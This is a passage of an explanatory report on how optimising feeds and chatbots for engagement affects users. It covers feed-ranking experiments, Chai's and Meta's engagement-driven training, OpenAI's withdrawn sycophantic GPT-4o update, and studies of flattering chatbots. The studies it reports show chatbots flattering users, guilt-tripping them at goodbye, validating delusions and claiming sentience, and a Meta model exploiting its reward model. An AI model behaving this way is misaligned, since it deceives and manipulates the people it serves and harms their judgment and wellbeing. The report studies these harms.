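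People who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in US attitudes, but the estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-degree effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry, and those who saw more felt angrier, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

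Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. So X may spread hostility partly because it promotes politics in general. This complicates the common assumption that hostility itself attracts engagement, though earlier research on toxic posts supports that assumption.

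In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. Their extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers for up to six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts higher if a classifier rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and another added news from credible sources.

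Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction is equivalent to two or three years of growth. The effect is still small, at 0.03 SD on the full polarisation index, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

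These results suggest that platforms could make their feeds less divisive while losing little engagement, but a system trained on engagement wouldn't necessarily do so. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, training produced the polarising strategy even though that strategy also gained very few clicks.

### How much do users choose for themselves?

Much of what people see on social media follows from their own decisions. Later studies recounted by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many researchers had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. On Facebook in 2020, the median user got about half of their content from politically like-minded sources and 15% from the other side, and reducing the like-minded share had no measurable effect on users' attitudes. The Twitter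 users who said which tweets they wanted also chose fewer from their political opponents. On this view, a feed mostly gives people what they would have looked for anyway, and blaming the algorithm understates their own responsibility.

The Twitter audit is evidence against part of this argument, because posts in the ranked feed were angrier than those from the accounts people had chosen to follow. The experiment on X is evidence against more of it, because the ranking also influenced whom people followed. Someone's list of accounts is therefore partly a product of earlier rankings. Comparing the two on a single day means treating the whole list as the user's free choice, which probably underestimates the algorithm's influence.

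Another objection is that trials on individual users can't detect effects on everyone at once. If a party posts more attacks because ranking rewards them, users in the experiment see those attacks in both the ranked and the chronological feed. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, even if ranking had made politics nastier for both. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 election experiments, and Facebook's internal reports suggest that parties do respond this way. Stray and colleagues likewise expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them, because people writing posts would adapt too.

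That expectation is reasonable but untested. The argument that short trials miss slow effects has less support so far, since six months of altered feeds produced a shift of 1.5 degrees while a week on X produced 2.1. The comparison is rough because the two studies changed different things and measured feelings slightly differently, but it gives no evidence that effects build up over time. Collective effects could be measured by an experiment that only platforms can run, in which a platform changes its ranking for everyone in some regions or language communities and compares them with others. The experiment would have to last long enough for publishers and politicians to notice that the incentives had changed.

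### Did the ranking systems learn to change people?

None of these experiments can show whether engagement-ranked feeds manipulate people. In the studies by Piccardi and Stray, the researchers decided what to promote. X's own ranking did change people's opinions, but nothing shows that this change produced the extra engagement. X's algorithm also promoted entertainment, which may be why people used X more.

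X's published code doesn't settle the question either. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that X has not released its training data or the final model. According to *X algorithm*, the company's description of its code, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions. A model trained only to predict these reactions accurately isn't directly rewarded for changing users so that they react more later.

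The incentive could still come from A/B tests, which may select for versions of a feed that change users, much as selection did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A platform could use its own records to check whether the versions that won past tests changed what users followed and clicked on more than the losing versions did. It could then test whether those changes accounted for the extra use.

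## What happened when companies trained chatbots on user signals?

Chatbot companies also use A/B tests to choose between versions. Three companies have described what happened when users' reactions guided those choices or the training itself. Chai Research and Meta reported large gains in engagement, but neither reported checking whether its chatbots had become more manipulative. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered users and urged them to act on impulse.

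### Chai's reward for replying

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that the most important quality of such a chatbot is being engaging. They assumed that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it and come back, so the company could judge replies by users' behaviour without paying annotators.

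Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. They trained a second, much smaller model to predict how users would react to a reply, but did not train the chatbot itself any further on user data. The chatbot generated four replies each time, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score, a method called best-of-4 sampling.

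The researchers tried reward models that predicted whether the user would send another message, whether the user would press a button to get a different reply, or how many stars the user would give. They then compared some of these models over 30 days on separate groups of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot with no reward model. Retention is the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

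| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% gain would mean about 13 returning users in every 100 instead of 10. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least, so a company that optimised only for conversation length would have missed most of the available gain in retention.

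Star ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Users had given four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating probably did little to distinguish the unusually good ones. A model that predicted three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

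Because the groups differed only in the reward model, this is strong evidence that choosing replies by users' predicted behaviour brings people back, but it doesn't show why. A better story would keep a user writing, but so would a reply that made them feel guilty for saying goodbye, if they stayed to apologise. The reward model would learn to favour both. The researchers did not examine what the selected replies contained.

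### How Meta trained its characters

Meta used a more elaborate process for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying language model. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

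Each new version started from conversations with earlier ones. Meta filtered its logs for privacy and safety, kept a varied sample and sent some of it to trained annotators. The annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies. They ranked the replies by how engaging they were and flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to predict the annotators' rankings.

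For each prompt sampled from user conversations, an existing model wrote several replies. The reward model scored them, and the best reply, if its score was high enough, became an example for the next version to imitate. The new version then went through RL, with the main reward coming from the annotators' reward model. Staff compared the result with the previous version on stored prompts, then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. Conversations with the released version supplied the data for the next one.

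Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up or a heart, or write a complaint. Only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up proved reliable enough to use. Meta used them as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the imitation examples, but did not include them in the RL reward.

Nie and colleagues give several reasons for this caution. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, so a model trained on those clicks learns to produce more of both. The researchers compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. Users also tend not to press the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but to press it once they have a final answer. A reward based on predicted thumbs-ups is therefore higher for long answers than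 for questions. In the medication case from the first section, such a reward would have discouraged the chatbot from asking what the medicine was for.

The predictors could also estimate ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without evaluating the reply. Thumbs-ups were more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, than in others, such as requests for images.

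Keeping these signals out of RL probably reduced the pressure to exploit them, but they still influenced training because they helped select the replies that the chatbot learned to imitate. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, only imitating the best-rated conversations also produced harmful behaviour, though more slowly. In a small study, Meta's researchers found that predicted continuation and thumbs-ups closely matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. This is unsurprising, since the annotators were judging which reply was more engaging. Their judgments were probably less noisy than users' clicks, but nobody had asked them which reply was better for the user.

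### Breadth and depth

Meta judged each version by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which people used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at least once.

Suppose a test tracks three users for a week. Ana chats every day and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 5, and Cara never chats. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 1/7 and 0, or 38%. Depth is 75 messages divided by two active users, or 37.5. If Ana doubles her messages, depth rises to 72.5 and breadth stays the same. If Ben stops chatting instead, breadth falls to 33%, but depth rises to 70 because the average no longer includes him. Depth can therefore rise because a few heavy users send more messages or because light users leave, so Meta needed both metrics.

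The next table compares each released version with the one it was meant to replace. The last two columns give the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Meta calculated it separately for prompts from ordinary users and from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
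|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gain in breadth (8.8%) and the largest gain in depth (19.4%) came from different versions. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both metrics, but by their figures only six did, because version 8's breadth fell slightly. That drop and some of the other small changes are within the margin of error.

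Some of the gains came from picture features rather than from training on people's reactions. Version 9 let users ask characters for pictures, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, and the researchers credit this change with much of that version's gain.

One of Meta's experiments better isolates the value of recent user data. Staff trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. So recent conversations made the chatbot more engaging, although in this experiment they supplied only the training prompts, not the reward.

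### The failure of version 12

Version 12 did better than any other release when the reward model scored responses to user prompts, beating its predecessor on 70.7% of them. But engagement breadth barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those its annotators compared. Strong training pushed version 12 towards replies outside that range, where a high score no longer meant that people would find them engaging. The same version won only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts, so the improvement did not carry over to a different set of conversations.

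Meta's reward models were not very accurate. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024, shortly before version 12 came out, picked the annotators' preferred reply in only 54.6% of live-chat comparisons from the next batch. Guessing would have got 50%. A later reward model reached 66.9% after that batch was added to its training data. Optimising hard against such a weak predictor is likely to amplify its mistakes, as with the rewards for flattery described earlier.

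Meta then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The researchers write that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts, and it also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. Version 12 differs from both in the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14. The researchers also treat a wide gap as a warning sign, and on these figures it looks like a better one than a high win rate, although a single failure is too little evidence to set a threshold for either.

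The chatbot could also pick up habits that the reward model never rewarded. In one test, the researchers removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might persist in the same way when the training prompts come from conversations with a flattering chatbot, but Meta did not test this.

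Version 12 had learned to exploit the reward model, and Meta found out because the version did not do well with users in an A/B test. The same test would not catch a version that exploited users. If a chatbot kept people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving, engagement would rise, and the result would look like an improvement.

### What Meta left unmeasured

Besides engagement, Meta tracked needless refusals, repetitive phrases, preachy replies, positive sentiment, how well characters followed their instructions, and scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It also used automated safety classifiers, human review and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

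Nie and colleagues report no measure of manipulation, emotional dependence, loneliness or wellbeing, although they describe entertainment, social connection and wellbeing as the purpose of the conversations and cite research on the emotional effects of chatbots. They also report no measure of sycophancy, which they had identified as a risk of training on thumbs-ups.

A chatbot that became more flattering could score better on some of Meta's metrics. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share without a preachy tone rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Both changes may well have been improvements, since few people want a fictional character to lecture them. But an automated judge that penalises moralising might also penalise a warning that a user needs, and the metrics don't show how often that happened.

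The A/B tests were also too short to detect dependence that develops over months. A person who chats on all seven days counts as fully engaged, even if they have stopped seeing their friends.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Both users and OpenAI identified manipulative behaviour in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

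The update combined the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with better use of ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had then probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

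OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Managers had to decide whether those impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and they chose to release it, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

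OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

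*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose this version. Engineers had made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

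The investigation also suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than it described. In the post-mortem, the company said testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result.

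Choosing HH from a handful of candidates resembles best-of-*N* sampling, with whole models in place of replies. As with feeds, such a test can select a version for its effect on users even if training never rewarded that effect. For instance, the version that praises people most might win because they return to it slightly more often. Users' reactions influenced both HH's training and its selection, and the two effects can't be separated using the company's account.

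Reverting to the earlier version, GG, also did not remove all the flattery. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't have caused those emails, or most of the longer-running harms that later led to lawsuits over GPT-4o.

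### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

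These promises mostly concern how the company decides whether to release a model. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and would refine its training methods to steer models away from sycophancy. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company had since changed how it used feedback, but doesn't describe the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether thumbs-up clicks were still part of the reward, or how much they counted.

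In its August statement, OpenAI also said that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. However, it said it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that they found ChatGPT useful enough to come back to.

Return visits are a better proxy for usefulness than time spent, since a chatbot can't raise them by dragging out a conversation. But someone may return every day because the chatbot helps with their work or because they have come to depend on its praise, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two. If the four employees are right about HH, people returned more often to the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

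Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, a decision some staff found controversial. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. When the reporters asked about this, a spokeswoman gave much the same answer as the August statement. The company described its aim as "healthy engagement".

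In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was colder. Four employees said that in October Turley told staff the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman also wanted to make "better use of user signals".

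This reporting shows that the commercial pressure persisted after OpenAI recognised the problem, but not that the company went back to rewarding flattery. A company can attract more daily users with faster answers or new features, and "better use" of user signals could in principle mean filtering out the biases that caused the problem in April.

### Which signals did what?

The three companies used people's reactions at different stages, as the table shows.

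| Company | What changed the chatbot itself | What chose between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Novels; user signals only picked which of four replies to show | Conversation length, then 30-day retention |
| Meta | Mainly annotators' rankings; predicted continuation and thumbs-ups helped to pick examples | Breadth and depth over seven days |
| OpenAI | Several rewards, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use |

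Chai's experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause, because the researchers changed one component and assigned users to separate groups. It shows that selecting replies for predicted engagement increases engagement. Meta's A/B tests also compared similar groups of users, so they show that most new versions were more engaging than the old ones. But each version combined new training data with other changes, and Meta did not report a test that isolated the effect of predicted continuation or thumbs-ups.

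OpenAI's account is the only one of the three that connects user ratings to manipulative behaviour, but its evidence about the cause is weaker. The new reward and the flattery arrived in the same update, and the theory and simulations described earlier predict that such a reward would lead to flattery. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that an internal review had similarly concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. However, several other things changed in the same update, and the previous version was already sycophantic.

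To measure how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would need to train the same update without them and compare how often each model flattered users. Its staff routinely test changes one at a time before combining them, so the company may already have some of the models it needs. The post-mortem includes no such comparison, and because the release tests did not cover sycophancy, the original results may not show the ratings' effect.

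## Do people reward chatbots that manipulate them?

Training on ratings or engagement can teach a chatbot to manipulate people only if manipulative replies get higher ratings or more engagement from those people than honest replies do. The simulations by Williams and colleagues assumed that some users would reward harmful replies, and the companies that used people's reactions to shape their chatbots did not measure this effect separately. Experiments with real people have tested parts of the link. People give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side in a dispute, and they send more messages to one that tries to stop them leaving. But some of these tactics also make people want to quit the app, so the behaviour a company rewards depends on which reaction it measures and how soon.

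### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. One test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or advice columnists had already answered. The human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because a chart in the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed the action nearly nine times out of ten.

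These percentages count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model's replies did so for 885 of the 3,027 requests, so roughly a quarter of all its replies clearly approved. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the less clear replies in other ways.

The models also approved of behaviour that was hard to defend. They sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were. The models also approved 47% of the time when given statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular human answer explained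 that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

In the third experiment, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% for feeling in the right and 28% for willingness to make amends.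 When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of reply, so these differences can be attributed to the replies. In the third experiment, however, the chatbots' behaviour came from a prompt. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite (Cheng and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The approving copy endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. The disapproving copy is less realistic, since an honest adviser would agree with some people, disagree with others and often do a little of both.

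People may therefore prefer the approving chatbot partly because they dislike being condemned. The gap between flattery and tactful, balanced advice is probably smaller than 9%, but the experiments can't show how much smaller because they had no neutral condition. The researchers had looked at neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. They measured whether people intended to come back, but not whether they did.

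### Flattery that passes for a neutral opinion

Participants who talked to the approving chatbot called it "objective", "fair" and "honest" about as often as those who talked to the disapproving one. Stanford (2026) suggests that people miss the flattery because chatbots rarely tell them outright that they are right. When a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model answered that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. Such flattery fits the definition of manipulation used here because users take it for an honest assessment.

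In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. Approval had more influence on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A warm, chatty style made no difference to their judgment, so making chatbots sound more like machines would probably not reduce this influence.

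In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments showed causation but questioned the human baselines. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's point that people flatter each other too, and that popular online comments may not reflect how they talk in real life. A friend is more likely to take your side in a quarrel than a stranger on Reddit. Meng also warned that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

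Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because many users see chatbots as neutral, and paid online workers gave similar verdicts. They left open whether friends and relatives would agree with the user as often as chatbots do. On empathy, they said they had varied warmth separately from approval and found that warmth did not explain the results.

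The finding that people prefer the flattering version holds even if Meng is right to object to the claim that chatbots flatter people unusually often. That preference is enough for training on ratings to encourage flattery.

### Replies to a goodbye

Optimising for engagement can reward a chatbot for doing things that people don't enjoy. De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. People said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The share rose with conversation length and exceeded half in the longest conversations. A farewell lets the app detect that a user is about to leave while there is still time to change their mind.

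The researchers audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. None of the farewells came from actual users of the apps, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by which of six manipulative tactics they used, if any.

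PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, whose makers run it as a public benefit corporation, never did.

Published summaries give the overall rate as either 37% or 43%. The counts support 37%, since 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish were manipulative. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31%. The 43% probably comes from an earlier draft, and the revised paper still says "nearly half" in one place. Excluding Chai as well as Flourish also gives 43% (347 of 800 replies), but the paper doesn't say whether the figure was calculated that way.

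To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie. Each person then said goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these lines and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

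| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
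| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The audit percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics. The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of manipulative replies.

The most effective line was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it sent about 16 times as many messages as those who got a neutral goodbye (the paper's own figure is up to 14 times more). That amounted to three or four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the line worked equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

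Questionnaire answers linked the extra messages to anger for all five tactics, and also to curiosity for the hint, so people were not staying for enjoyment. Among those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person answered the plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A metric that counts messages would score that reply as a success for the plea.

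Whether a company's metrics reward these tactics depends on how long a period they cover. The plea and the restraint produced more messages straight away but made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a reward based on return visits might discourage both. It would probably not discourage the hint, which gained the most messages and did not significantly increase people's intention to quit, although they saw it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. But participants saw the hint only once, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may tire of it. De Freitas and colleagues have also reported that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

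The experiments show a causal effect, but they tested lines that the researchers had written into the chat. The audit found manipulation in commercial products, where it could have come from training, from developers' instructions or from the characters that users and companies create. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these was the source.

Their figures give some reason to doubt that the companies had trained heavily on what happens after a goodbye. If the companies had, the hint should be the most common tactic, but it appeared in only 16% of manipulative replies, and the most common tactic was one of the least effective. Of the five apps that used such tactics, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it had previously selected replies by predicted engagement. This is weak evidence, since Chai may have changed its methods and the audit covered only very short conversations. But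 a language model trained on many stories about possessive lovers could produce these lines without being rewarded for them.

### Thumbs-up ratings for risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people rate such behaviour outside an experiment. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million of users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was leaving moral judgments to the chatbot, and that the user was leaving personal decisions and actions to it.

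Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

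These categories are broader than manipulation and include users who asked for tarot readings or wanted someone else to write a difficult message for them. But Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by validating them. In some conversations, it responded with "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" when people described ordinary events as proof that someone was stalking them. Most of these users were looking for confirmation, and each reply gave them something they could treat as further evidence.

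The researchers also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise only because people rate personal conversations more generously than failed attempts to fix code.

When there were signs that harm had already occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Thumbs-ups were still above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by cancelling subscriptions or confronting a supposed conspirator. But they were well below average when users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted or accepting its moral verdict. One cluster of these users made comments like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the random sample from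 December, signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%.

The ratings are low partly because the researchers often identified these cases from users saying that they regretted what they had done. Someone who regrets a message the next day may never return to the conversation to say so, and any thumbs-up they gave earlier would stand. People who still believe something false have no reason to give a bad rating. User ratings can therefore penalise harm that people notice in time, but they are likely to miss or even reward other harm.

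This evidence is correlational. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who seek validation may give more thumbs-ups whatever the reply. The version of Claude that Anthropic had released behaved this way in response to users' requests, without an experimental prompt or script. The study doesn't show which part of Claude's training was responsible.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the bias in user ratings carries over into a reward model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to elicit risky replies. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best from samples of increasing size. The share of risky replies among its picks changed little as the samples grew.

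That result weakens the link between ratings and training, because it suggests that a developer can build a reward that doesn't reproduce users' preference for risky replies. But this reward model did not reliably discourage those replies either. An average close to zero could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found when they tested which answers receive higher rewards.

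### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Time in conversation is another signal that could reward manipulation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Another AI model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

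The chatbots flattered or affirmed these users in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest than after other messages. They also continued longer after the chatbot claimed sentience, though the difference was smaller.

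Moore and colleagues allowed for how far into the conversation each message came, but they did not assign people to more or less romantic chatbots. They accept that romance may keep people talking, or that people who are already absorbed may turn the conversation to romance. The study also has no comparison group of people who came to no harm, so it can't show how often the same messages lead to long but harmless conversations.

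Users also shaped the chatbots' behaviour. One person had the chatbot write a description of its own personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring the same character back. Such instructions make it harder to tell which behaviour came from training. Still, a company that rewarded conversation length would reinforce messages like these whether or not they had caused people to stay, because training on logged behaviour doesn't distinguish the two cases.

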